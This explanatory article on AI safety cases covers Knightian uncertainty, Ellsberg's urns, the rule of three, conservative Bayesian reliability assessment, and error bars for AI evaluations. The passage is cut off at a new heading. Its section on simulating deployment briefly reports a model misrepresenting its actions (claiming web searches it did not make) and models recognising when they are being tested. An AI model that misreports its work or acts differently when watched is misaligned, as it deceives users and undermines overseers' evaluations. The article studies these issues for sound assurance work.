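# Measured failure rates and judged probabilities in safety cases for new AI systems

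## What does a safety case claim, and on what kinds of evidence can its numbers rest?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Whoever is responsible for the system states a top-level claim and splits it into narrower claims, until each of the narrowest rests on something an outsider can inspect, such as a test result, a design analysis, or a maintenance record. The argument itself is the set of reasons for thinking that the lower claims, if true, make the higher ones true.

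The method comes from industries where one failure can kill many people. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) says it is six decades old and singles out nuclear power, defence and car-making; *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) adds offshore installations, aviation and railways. Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, came to it much later. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), they turned to it because explaining why a system is safe enough matters more as systems become more capable. In *Safety cases at AISI*, written before February 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute reasoned that tests of ability were enough for the models of the day, because those models lacked the abilities needed for the worst harms, such as an irreversible loss of human control. It expected more capable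 models to need more than such tests.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) report in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases now appear in the safety policies of leading developers and in the International AI Safety Report. They also find significant limitations in how AI researchers have borrowed the method, and note that two of the founding papers on AI safety cases justify it by its use in other industries. That justification is limited because a nuclear engineer can often look up how many times a given type of pump has failed, while someone writing a safety case for a new AI model may have no such record for the harm that matters most and has to rely on something else.

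### The cyber-misuse claim

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, for example, the top-level claim about hacking is "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses the template as its test case and shows how this claim divides into two parts. The first is that the system would not make attackers who use conventional methods any more effective in any realistic setting, even with its safeguards off, and the second is that it poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. Specialists call this an inability argument because it rests on what the system cannot do. A developer whose model does have the dangerous ability must argue instead that controls contain that ability, or that the model can be trusted not to use it.

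Evidence enters at the bottom of the structure in two steps. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed the Assurance 2.0 method for building safety cases, illustrate these steps with ordinary software in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025). The first step is a claim about what somebody measured, namely that the tests exercised the program's code to a specified degree. The second is a claim that is useful to the argument, that the program contains no unreachable code, such as leftover debugging routines that a fault might set running. The second claim follows from the first only under a condition, for example that the engineers measured coverage on the code the machine executes and not on the source text.

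A cyber safety case might use the result that a model solved none of forty hacking exercises to support the claim that criminals would gain nothing from it. That inference depends on the demanding assumptions that the exercises resemble real attacks and that the testers got the best out of the model. Anyone can check the exercise results, but whether the assumptions hold is a matter of judgement.

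Barrett and colleagues note that people often define risk as some product of how bad a harm would be and how probable it is, so calling a risk "unacceptable" also implies a probability, even if none is stated. In some industries, a standard helps to set that probability. ISO 26262 for car electronics and DO-178C for aircraft software specify how much rigour a given level of risk requires. Frontier AI has no equivalent standard, so each developer decides how much assurance is enough.

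### Two numbers that look alike

A safety case might report that a relay in a shutdown system has failed 3 times in 100,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion when the system requires the relay to operate. Another might give an expert's estimate of a 1 in 1,000 chance that, within a year of release, an AI model will help cause a kind of cyber disaster that has never happened.

The relay's failure rate comes to 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000. The figure for the disaster is some thirty times higher, but comparing them is nearly worthless because one is per demand, the other is per year, and the two are different kinds of probability.

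The relay's figure is a frequency, meaning that over a long run of similar demands, about 3 in every 100,000 will fail. The expert's figure expresses a degree of belief, since there is no run of similar releases in which to count disasters. *Risk, Ambiguity and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) quotes the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who gave such numbers a meaning by tying them to bets. On his account, a probability of one third corresponds to the kind of belief that would lead to a bet at 2 to 1. By the same rule, the expert who says 1 in 1,000 should regard odds of 999 to 1 against the disaster as fair.

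New evidence also affects the two figures very differently. Another 100,000 demands on the relay would make the estimate of its failure rate more precise or show that it was wrong. A year without a cyber disaster gives almost no reason to change the expert's figure, because such a year was likely whether the right number was 1 in 50, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

Engineers use two terms to describe part of this difference. Aleatory uncertainty is chance variation in the world, such as how many sensors will fail during a mission (Bloomfield and Rushby's example). Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge about the world, such as whether the evidence for some property of the system is really conclusive. The relay involves both, because even someone who knew its failure rate exactly could not say whether it will work next time (aleatory), and three failures are not enough to establish that rate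 exactly (epistemic). More testing reduces only the epistemic uncertainty. To reduce the aleatory uncertainty, the engineer has to fit a better relay or add a spare. The expert's 1 in 1,000 mostly reflects epistemic uncertainty about the model, the attackers and the defences.

Some critics want to keep figures of this second kind out of safety cases because they think the figures give a false sense of precision. Bloomfield and Rushby take this worry seriously, and they describe two episodes that show the danger of both leaving numbers out and using them without asking where they came from. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, and the misunderstanding contributed to a major strategic failure. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, engineers had serious but unquantified doubts about how its O-ring seals would perform in the cold,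 while managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty.

### Knight's distinction

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight sorted probabilities by how people arrive at them. Some can be calculated, such as the chance of rolling a six with a perfect die. Others come from counting, as when an insurer tabulates how many buildings of a given type burn down in a year. In the remaining cases there is, in Knight's words, "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances", and people can only estimate. His example is a manufacturer deciding whether to expand a factory. That decision is too nearly unique for anyone to collect similar ones and count how they turned out.

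Knight called the measurable kind "risk" and the unmeasurable kind "uncertainty", and economists still speak of Knightian uncertainty. For him, the practical difference was that grouping many cases of risk makes the total loss predictable. A champagne maker cannot tell which bottles will burst, but a nearly constant share of them does, so the loss can be treated as a fixed cost. A one-off decision cannot be pooled in this way.

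The relay's failure rate is a counted probability, like the insurer's figure for buildings, while the probability of a cyber disaster is an estimate, like the manufacturer's for his extension. Knight qualified this distinction in two ways that simplified versions of it leave out. First, he held that the difference is one of degree, since nothing is so unusual that it resembles nothing else. Second, he held that a counted probability also needs judgement, because anyone who expects past proportions to continue must first judge that only chance separates the cases in the group. An engineer who applies the relay's rate of 3 in 100,000 to next year, for example, assumes that next year's demands will be like last year's. A measured rate therefore involves some judgement, though far less than a figure with no count behind it.

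### Ellsberg's two urns

If the best available figure is 1 in 1,000, it may not matter to a decision-maker whether that figure was measured or judged. This was roughly the position of the leading theory of rational choice in the 1950s, which the statistician Leonard Savage had built on axioms. People whose choices obey the axioms act as if they had a definite probability for every event, whether or not anyone has counted how often such events occur.

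Daniel Ellsberg devised a choice that challenges the theory. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Another holds 100 balls, all red or black, in an unknown proportion. You win $100 if you draw a ball of the winning colour. Which urn would you rather draw from if that colour is red, and which if it is black?

Most of the people Ellsberg asked did not care which colour they bet on, but they preferred the 50/50 urn whether they were betting on red or on black. No single probability of drawing red from the undisclosed urn fits both preferences. If a person gives red a probability of p, black has probability 1 − p, because the urn holds only red and black.

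- Preferring the 50/50 urn for red means that 1/2 > p.
- Preferring it for black means that 1/2 > 1 − p, which is the same as p > 1/2.

No number is both below and above one half. The minority who preferred the undisclosed urn for both colours face the same contradiction, because their choices imply that each colour has a probability above one half.

This is thin evidence of how people in general behave, because Ellsberg put hypothetical questions to colleagues and seminar audiences, with no money at stake. The result carries weight because several of those colleagues were leading decision theorists who understood which axiom they were breaking, thought it over, and stood by their choices. Savage was one of them, at least when Ellsberg last tested him. Others, including the economist Paul Samuelson, kept to the axioms. Howard Raiffa, another theorist, was tempted by the answers that break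 the axioms and, on Ellsberg's account, concluded that people need more training in them. Knight had imagined nearly the same comparison forty years earlier and mistakenly supposed that a person who didn't know the proportions in an urn would have to bet as though the colours were equally likely.

Ellsberg's explanation was that people consider the quality of their information as well as the size of the prize and the likelihood of winning it. That quality depends on how much information there is, how reliable it is, and whether the sources agree. He called a situation ambiguous when the information is so poor that a person has little confidence in any one probability over the alternatives. He argued that the estimate should already reflect any evidence for red over black, but that a person who has arrived at one half can still ask how far to trust that estimate. He expected ambiguity wherever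 evidence is scarce or conflicting, and included the results of research and development among his examples. In such cases, he found, many people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply. Decision theorists still disagree about whether people should act this way.

The urn example applies to safety cases. Suppose a regulator receives two files, each with a stated risk of 1 in 1,000, one based on a long operating record and the other on a panel's opinion. A regulator who treats the files differently because of the knowledge behind the figures is responding as Ellsberg's colleagues did to the urns.

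The comparison fails in important ways, though. Ellsberg's subjects knew that every ball was red or black, even though they didn't know the proportions. Half of the cyber-misuse claim concerns novel attacks, which nobody has described yet, and there is no sensible way to spread probabilities over possibilities that no one can list. Attackers also look for whatever the testers missed, and Ellsberg's example has no such adversary. Finally, the contradiction in his example is visible only because the same person bets on both colours. A regulator who rejects the panel's file makes a single decision, which may look the same from outside as that of someone who thinks the true risk is 1 in 200.

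### A probability in the claim, and confidence about the claim

Knight noticed that a businessman makes two judgements, one about how a venture will turn out and another about how much to trust the first. Safety cases also contain both kinds of judgement, which are easy to confuse because both can be expressed as probabilities.

Some safety cases include a probability in their main claim. A case for a nuclear protection system, for example, may conclude that the system's probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that it fails on one randomly chosen occasion when the plant needs it, is at most 1 in 1,000. Bloomfield and Rushby call this internal assessment. In other cases the main claim has no number ("the system is correct"), and an assessor judges from outside the argument how strongly to believe it, which they call external assessment. They suggest that a case could combine the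 two, handling chance variation inside the argument and assessing lack of knowledge from outside. An assessor might then be 95% sure that the pfd is at most 1 in 1,000. The remaining 5% is the assessor's probability that the pfd is higher, and the claim sets no limit on how much higher.

Barrett and colleagues explain the difference with a weather forecaster who predicts sun all day. If such forecasts have been wrong one time in twenty, the forecaster can attach 95% confidence to the prediction. The analogy makes confidence in an AI safety case look better founded than it is, because the forecaster's 95% comes from a record of past forecasts, and a developer releasing a new kind of model has no comparable record of earlier safety cases to score.

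The same paper points out that a developer can trade the strength of a claim against confidence in it. "The system poses no cyber risk" is a strong claim that deserves little confidence. "The probability of cyber harm above $X billion is at most Y%" is weaker and easier to be confident in. A reader who sees only the confidence figure cannot tell how strong a claim the developer made.

The word "confidence" causes confusion because it has at least three meanings in this field. Suppose a report on a relay states 95% confidence that the relay's failure rate is below 8 in 100,000.

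They may mean confidence in a claim, which is an assessor's degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that the claim is true. Bloomfield and Rushby use the word this way and acknowledge that such confidence is a subjective judgement. They call the remainder, here 5%, doubt.

When engineers state 95% confidence in a failure rate, they may mean a statistical confidence level. If a relay fails three times in 100,000 demands, the standard calculation gives a 95% upper limit of about 7.8 failures in 100,000. The 95% describes the procedure. If engineers repeated the test many times and calculated a limit each time, at least 95% of those limits would lie above the true rate. It does not follow that anyone should be 95% sure that this relay's true rate is below its limit. An engineer who had just learned that the relay came from a faulty batch would be far less sure, but the calculation would give the same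 limit.

Or they may be using the word as Ellsberg did, for the quality of the information behind a number. Risk analysts also call this strength of evidence and rate it separately from the probability. In this sense, one can have high confidence in a probability of one half for the 50/50 urn and low confidence in the same probability for the other urn. A percentage is the wrong way to express this kind of confidence. An expert who offers 1 in 1,000 "with low confidence" means that the information behind the number is weak, not that the claim is probably false.

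## How low a failure rate can testing demonstrate?

The relay's upper limit of 7.8 failures in 100,000 demands came from a test in which it failed three times. For a safety-critical system, assessors usually want a test with no failures. Dividing zero failures by any number of trials gives a failure rate of zero, which isn't credible, so engineers work out the highest true rate at which that many trials could plausibly pass without a failure.

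### No failures in n trials

Take a protection system with a pfd of p, and suppose that its demands are independent, so that the outcome of one demand does not change the chance of failure on the next. The system handles one demand correctly with probability 1 − p, and n demands in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run of n would happen only 5% of the time:

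(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

To support the claim "pfd at most 0.001" at the 95% level, a tester needs 2,995 failure-free trials (the exact equation gives 2,994.2). A limit of 0.0001 takes 29,956. At the 99% level, the number of trials is about 4.6 divided by the limit, rather than 3 divided by the limit, and the two tests grow to 4,603 and 46,050 trials. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% therefore takes about 54% more trials, while each tenfold cut in the failure rate takes about ten times as many.

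Both limits were targets at the British nuclear power station Sizewell B. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), the target was 1 in 1,000 for the software-based primary protection system and 1 in 10,000 for the hardwired secondary system. A test rig that simulates demands can run as many tests as targets like these require. Short tests can't rule out much higher rates. The model in the last section solved none of forty hacking exercises, but at the 95% confidence level it could still solve up to 7% of similar exercises.

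The calculation assumes that the demands are independent, that p stays constant, and that somebody notices every failure. It also assumes that the test presents each kind of situation as often as real use does. This distribution of situations, called the operational profile, is hard to reproduce for AI models. The formula's result doesn't show whether any of these assumptions is false.

For a system that runs continuously, such as a flight computer, engineers count failures per hour. If the failure rate r is constant, the chance of T hours without failure is e^(−rT), so after T failure-free hours the 95% upper confidence limit on r is about 3/T. Showing a rate of at most one failure per billion hours therefore takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years.

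### Tests with failures

When failures have occurred, the same reasoning gives the upper limit. With x failures in n trials, the limit is the value of p at which x or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time:

sum over k from 0 to x of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) = 0.05

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n trials fail. When x = 0, only the first term remains, which gives the equation above. With more failures, there is no simple formula for p, but a computer can solve for it immediately.

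| Failures in the test | 95% upper limit | Trials needed to show pfd at most 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 2,995 |
| 1 | 4.74/n | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 6.30/n | about 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.75/n | about 7,750 |

An engineer who also wants a lower limit finds the value of p at which x or more failures would have a probability of 2.5%, and uses 2.5% for the upper limit too. For the relay, the interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8 failures per 100,000 demands. This is the Clopper–Pearson interval, also called the exact interval because it uses the binomial probabilities directly instead of a bell-curve approximation, which works badly when failures are few. Its 95% guarantee holds if the number of trials is fixed in advance, but not if the tester continues until the limit looks good enough.

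In practice, engineers who see a failure repair the fault, but the repair can introduce a new one, so restarting the test count from zero can be too optimistic. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program, and that only a long period of operation afterwards gives grounds for trusting it. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more cautious to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the repair changed nothing.

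### Where testing runs out

These calculations became well known because of a civil aviation requirement that a critical system have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. The requirement is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini quote an estimate that if a system only just met it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over thirty years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

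In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so the expected wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Stopping at the first failure would also leave a large chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting the system. To have only a 5% chance of rejecting a good system and about a 1% chance of accepting one that fails ten times as often, the testers would have to wait for three failures, which would take 342 years with 10,000 copies.

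A system that receives few demands is easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system with one input a day needs 1.3 years of testing to meet the same target, and one with one input a month needs 16 days. A flight-control computer reads its inputs ten times a second or more, so its tests cannot run much faster than real flight. Many copies of an AI model can easily run side by side, so the obstacle is more often making the trials resemble real use than running enough of them.

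Engineers have tried several ways around the limit. One is to test a program, repair each fault, and extrapolate the improvement. Littlewood and Strigini show diminishing returns in data from a command and control system, where the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold while the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. Returns diminish because faults that cause frequent failures turn up early, and those that remain rarely cause failures. In one set of large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement curves of six experimental programs to the aviation target. Finding just the last bug that had to be removed to reach the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, assuming the curves keep their shape far beyond the data.

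Another way is redundancy. Three separately written programs that vote on each output could be far more reliable than any one of them if they fail independently. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of a program each ran on a million inputs, and they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so where one version fails, the next is more likely to fail as well. Experiments also can't establish independence at very low failure rates. If three versions each fail once in 10,000 hours and their failures are independent, at least two would fail together about 3 times in 100 million hours. Even if the true figure were three times higher, it would take over 1,000 years of testing to have a reasonable chance of seeing one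 joint failure.

A good record with earlier products gives only limited assurance about a new one. Suppose a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the assessor initially considered every success rate equally likely. The probability that it succeeds next time is then (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, so the new product still has about an 8% chance of falling short.

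Littlewood and Strigini also put the basic problem in Bayesian terms. A Bayesian assessor starts with a prior, meaning a distribution of belief over the possible failure rates, and updates it on the test results to get a posterior. Suppose the assessor starts close to ignorance, with belief spread evenly over all failure rates r, and then sees t hours without failure. Each rate now carries weight in proportion to e^(−rt), the chance that such a system would have lasted so long. Averaging the chance of surviving a further s hours over those weights gives

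t / (t + s)

When s equals t, the probability is one half. A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running for another thousand without failure. To show an even chance of surviving a further billion hours, testers would need to observe a billion hours without failure.

Littlewood and Strigini themselves call the even spread rather unrealistic. An assessor who brings prior knowledge to the test can reach a stronger conclusion, but that conclusion then depends almost entirely on the prior knowledge. Littlewood and Strigini ask what someone would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after only 1,000 hours without failure, that a system has a 50% chance of lasting a million. Under one prior that meets this condition, that chance was already 46% before the test began.

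Some systems may still be extremely reliable. American telephone exchanges reportedly kept within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year for a long time. Littlewood and Strigini claim that nobody could have known in advance that they would, and I see no statistical way around that, because the evidence is missing and no method of analysis can supply it. They advise designing plants and vehicles so that no single program has to be so reliable. British nuclear guidance of the time did this by forbidding anyone to assume a pfd better than 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software. The international standard IEC 61508 is less consistent on this point. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of it highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at the most demanding safety level, while another part acknowledges that such testing can hardly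 demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Deaths per mile

Self-driving cars made the rule of three familiar outside engineering. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock asked how far such cars would have to be driven to show that they were safe, using the 2013 American rate of 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles for comparison. If each mile counts as a trial, showing with 95% confidence that the cars' rate is no higher takes 3 divided by 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance, which was not feasible for a test fleet in 2016.

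A commercial fleet covers such distances sooner. If it drives 100 million miles without a death, the same arithmetic puts the upper limit on its death rate at 3 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate. To show that the cars are as safe as human drivers, the fleet must drive 275 million miles with no deaths, about 435 million with one, or about 580 million with two. Showing that they are twice as safe doubles each distance.

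Such a record also needs interpretation. The 2013 rate averages over all roads, weather and drivers, so a fleet that keeps to city streets in a mild climate should be compared with a different rate. Operators change their software, and miles driven by an old version count only if the change did not raise the risk. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so their rate can be measured much earlier, but inferring fewer deaths from fewer injuries requires a judgement about how the two are related. Most of the miles needed to establish the fleet's death rate are driven after the decision to put the cars on the road.

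### Asserting little and assuming the worst

Because an assessor's prior matters so much, it should contain only beliefs the assessor can defend. A full prior assigns a probability to every range of failure rates, and few assessors have evidence for all of those probabilities. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, lets the assessor state one or two beliefs and then uses the least favourable prior that fits them. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) reviews the basic version, which works as follows.

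1. The assessor states a single belief: with probability q, the pfd is no higher than some very low value e. The claim to be supported is weaker, namely that the pfd is at most p, where p is larger than e.
2. The favourable share of belief, q, could lie anywhere from 0 to e. A clean test counts least in its favour if all of it sits at e, where a clean run is least likely.
3. The other share, 1 − q, could lie anywhere above e. Any of it between e and p would help the claim, so the worst case puts none there. It puts all of it just above p, where the claim is false but a clean run is as likely as it can be.
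4. Bayes' theorem then gives the lowest confidence in the claim that n failure-free trials allow:

q(1 − e)^n / [q(1 − e)^n + (1 − q)(1 − p)^n]

Suppose the claim is a pfd of at most 0.001, the assessor is 90% sure that the pfd is at most 0.0001, and the system passes 1,000 trials. A system with a pfd of 0.0001 would pass them all with probability 0.905, and one with a pfd just above 0.001 would do so with probability 0.368. The formula gives 0.814/(0.814 + 0.037), which is about 0.957. Passing the trials cuts the doubt from 10% to 4.3%.

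The assessor already had most of that confidence before the test. If the assessor had started with a confidence of only 0.5, the same clean test would have raised it to 0.71. The table shows how many clean trials the assessor needs for different starting beliefs, with e and p unchanged.

| Initial belief that the pfd is at most 0.0001 | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence |
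|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 | 7,543 |
| 50% | 3,270 | 5,103 |
| 90% | 830 | 2,663 |

The rule of three requires 2,995 trials for 95% confidence, so starting with a 90% belief appears to reduce the number needed by more than 2,000. Starting at 50% gives no reduction. The comparison is loose, because the 95% reached from an initial belief is itself a degree of belief, while the 95% in the rule of three is a property of the procedure. To get the reduction, somebody has to justify the initial 90% from design analysis, the development process or experience with similar systems.

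The value of e matters too. An assessor who is 90% sure only that the pfd is at most 0.001, the limit in the claim, stays at 90% however long the system runs without failure. This is because, in the worst case, the favourable belief is that the pfd is exactly 0.001 and the unfavourable belief is that it is just above, and testing cannot distinguish between the two values. To gain confidence from testing, the assessor needs some reason to think the system is much better than the claim requires.

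One failure does even more damage because it reduces worst-case confidence to zero. The single belief allows the favourable 90% of the probability to sit at a pfd of exactly zero, and a failure rules that value out. To prevent this loss of confidence, the assessor must also justify a lower bound on the failure rate. For self-driving cars, Salako and Zhao use one fatal event in a million billion miles. With that bound, confidence can recover after a failure, but only over a very long distance.

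Salako and Muhammad extended the approach in 2025 to assessors who can give probabilities for several ranges of pfd. Their method considers every way of spreading belief within those ranges and finds the lowest probability that the system handles its next m demands correctly. This is a different quantity from confidence in a limit on the pfd. Earlier work had mostly solved these worst-case problems one special case at a time. When the test has no failures, the worst case puts all the probability for each range at the point nearest a single critical value, a pfd low enough to make the clean record plausible and high enough to make failure in the next m demands a concern.

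The main example compares this method with an even spread of belief over every pfd from 0 to 1. For a 99% chance of handling the next 46 demands, an assessor who starts with the even spread needs 4,602 failure-free demands. The conservative assessor gives the same probabilities to three pfd ranges, divided at 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, but assumes nothing about how belief is spread within them, and needs 46,861. The tenfold difference comes entirely from the assumed spread within the ranges, for which there may be no evidence.

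One objection is that nobody really believes in a prior made of a few spikes, and that a regulator who insists on it will reject good systems. Salako and Muhammad accept that the spikes are not the assessor's own beliefs. They reply that the evidence has not excluded them, so an assessor who finds the result too harsh should look for more evidence. This fairly describes what the evidence proves, but it doesn't settle how many good systems a regulator should be willing to reject for the sake of caution. The worst prior also depends on the question, so a prior that is cautious about the next 46 demands may not be cautious about a limit on the pfd.

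### When the tests are correlated

All these results, from the rule of three onwards, assume that trials are independent, which is often false. A car that meets sudden fog may make several mistakes in a row, and a program may keep failing after one failure corrupts its memory. Successes can also cluster, for instance when a test generator keeps producing easy cases.

Salako and Zhao model dependence between trials with two unknowns, the pfd and the probability that one failure is followed by another. Trials are independent if the two are equal, and outcomes cluster if the second is higher. In the extreme case, every trial repeats the first outcome, so a million trials without failure give no more evidence about the pfd than one does. A system with a pfd just above 0.001 would then pass a test of any length with a probability of about 0.999.

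The extreme case can matter even if the assessor does not believe in it. In the example with q = 0.9, if the assessor gives a 5% probability to positively correlated trials, then in the worst case all of that 5% goes to the extreme case, with a pfd just above the limit.

| Clean trials | Confidence if trials are independent | Confidence with 5% belief in positive correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
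| 1,000 | 0.957 | 0.923 |
| 2,200 | 0.985 | 0.929 |
| 10,000 | above 0.999 | 0.869 |
| 50,000 | above 0.999 | 0.108 |

Confidence peaks at about 93%, short of 95%, and then falls towards zero as the number of trials without a failure grows. Even a system with a pfd of 0.0001 should fail about five times in 50,000 independent trials. If it has not failed once, the likelier explanation is a problem with the test. Salako and Zhao suggest that the test cases may be unrepresentatively easy, or that the checking program may miss failures.

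If the assessor has reason to think that the software may contain no faults at all, confidence no longer collapses, because a perfect system explains a long run without failures as well as a broken test does. But with 70% belief in perfection and 5% belief in positive correlation between test results, worst-case confidence in a pfd of at most 0.0001 still levels off at about 93%. Assessors can hardly assume that a large AI model may be free of faults; Salako and Zhao reject that assumption even for the machine-learning software in cars.

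A few failures among many successes can also help, because they rule out the most pessimistic explanation, that the system's first outcome repeats for ever. With enough further successes, confidence can then approach certainty, but only if the assessor's initial belief in the system is strong enough compared with the suspicion of correlation. If a test produces no failures, the assessor has to show separately, rather than by running more trials, that the cases are hard enough and that the checker catches failures, for example by planting known faults and seeing whether the checker finds them.

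## When does a failure rate measured on an AI model hold in use?

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 test conversations with a new model and finds no harmful reply. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. That limit applies to next month's users only if the tests are representative, the trials are independent, the system is unchanged and no failures went unnoticed. Engineers make the same assumptions about relays. Applying the limit to AI models requires two more assumptions, because a model may behave differently in a test and some users deliberately look for failures.

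### Tests drawn from real use

The operational profile of a chat model is the mix of prompts that millions of people type into it. Safety testers usually write their own prompts, or pick ones that have caused trouble before. This is a good way to find faults, but the resulting failure rate applies only to those prompts.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tried to sample the profile directly in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. A grading model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies showing each kind was the forecast of its rate after release, which the researchers later compared with the real rate, measured by the same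 grading model.

When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, these forecasts predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for forecasts from deliberately difficult prompts. The forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. For GPT-5.4, however, assuming no change from the previous model worked about as well overall, partly because many rates barely changed. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between their copy of ChatGPT's software and the live product, so more test conversations would not have corrected it. The sample also excluded business customers, the programming tool Codex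 and every conversation with a file attached.

Real conversations are also useful because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in use, and conventional tests are easy to recognise. When Williams and colleagues had a model sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labelled nearly all the transcripts from conventional test sets as tests, compared with about 5% of the real conversations and about 5% of the simulated ones. This shows that models could tell the difference, but not that they act on it.

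Even a good sample goes out of date. In the same data, the typical misbehaviour rate varied more during one model's time in service than between one model and the next. OpenAI was adjusting the model's standing instructions then, so it is unclear how much of the variation came from users. Whatever the cause, a product's failure rate can change while its name stays the same, and a developer who keeps quoting the old rate is assuming that nothing since the measurement has affected it.

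### How many independent trials a test contains

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought standard survey statistics to AI testing at a time when most developers reported bare scores. He treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger imagined population of questions. If the n questions are independent and the model gets a share s of them right, the standard error, which measures how far such a share typically falls from the population's, is

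√(s(1 − s)/n)

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of s.

Many tests contain questions in groups, such as several questions about one passage of text. A model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which social scientists developed for surveys that sample whole households or schools. It adds a term for every pair of different questions i and j in the same group:

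SE²(clustered) = SE²(simple) + (1/n²) × sum of (s_i − s)(s_j − s)

Here s_i is the score on question i, and the sum includes each pair in both orders. If scores within a group are unrelated, the products tend to cancel. If they always agree, each group counts as a single question. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error for an Anthropic model was three times the simple error. About 1,000 independent questions would have given the same precision.

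Repeating questions causes a similar problem. If a tester puts each question to the model K times, the variance of the average score is

(variance between questions + average variance within a question / K) / n

Repeating questions reduces only the uncertainty that comes from the model answering the same question differently each time. A tester who asks 100 questions 30 times each has 3,000 answers but has still sampled only 100 of the situations that users might create.

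The standard error doesn't work for rare failures, because both formulas give zero when a test finds none. The exact limits in the last section avoid this problem, but they require an appropriate value of n. The cautious choice for n is the number of groups. If the 3,000 answers without failures came from 100 questions, setting n to 100 gives an upper limit of about 3%, thirty times the limit for 3,000 independent trials.

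Practice has since moved slowly towards Miller's recommendations. In its *New Report* on evaluation statistics (February 2026), NIST, the American standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. The interval is wider for the wider universe, and two models can differ clearly on the test questions but not on that universe. NIST asks evaluators to choose a statistical model openly and disclose its assumptions. It demonstrates a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty separately from the AI model's inconsistency in answering it. NIST also sought comments on draft guidance for automated tests. According to ExecutiveGov, the draft recommends intervals or standard errors and warns against applying results beyond a test's intended scope.

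*evalci* (2026) presents a software library for clustered errors and related methods, on the grounds that the statistics had long existed without a standard tool. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has released a tool that keeps a test running where results are uncertain and stops it where they are precise or stable enough. This saves computing, but any interval calculated afterwards has to allow for the stopping rule. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document with gaps in three areas that safety cases depend on heavily. It covers neither the interpretation of results nor attempts to defeat safeguards, and it refers readers elsewhere for the special problems of testing agents, meaning models that act through tools over many steps.

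The wider universe in NIST's scheme consists of questions similar to those in the test. This doesn't make the test questions representative of use, so a developer still has to argue that users ask such questions.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

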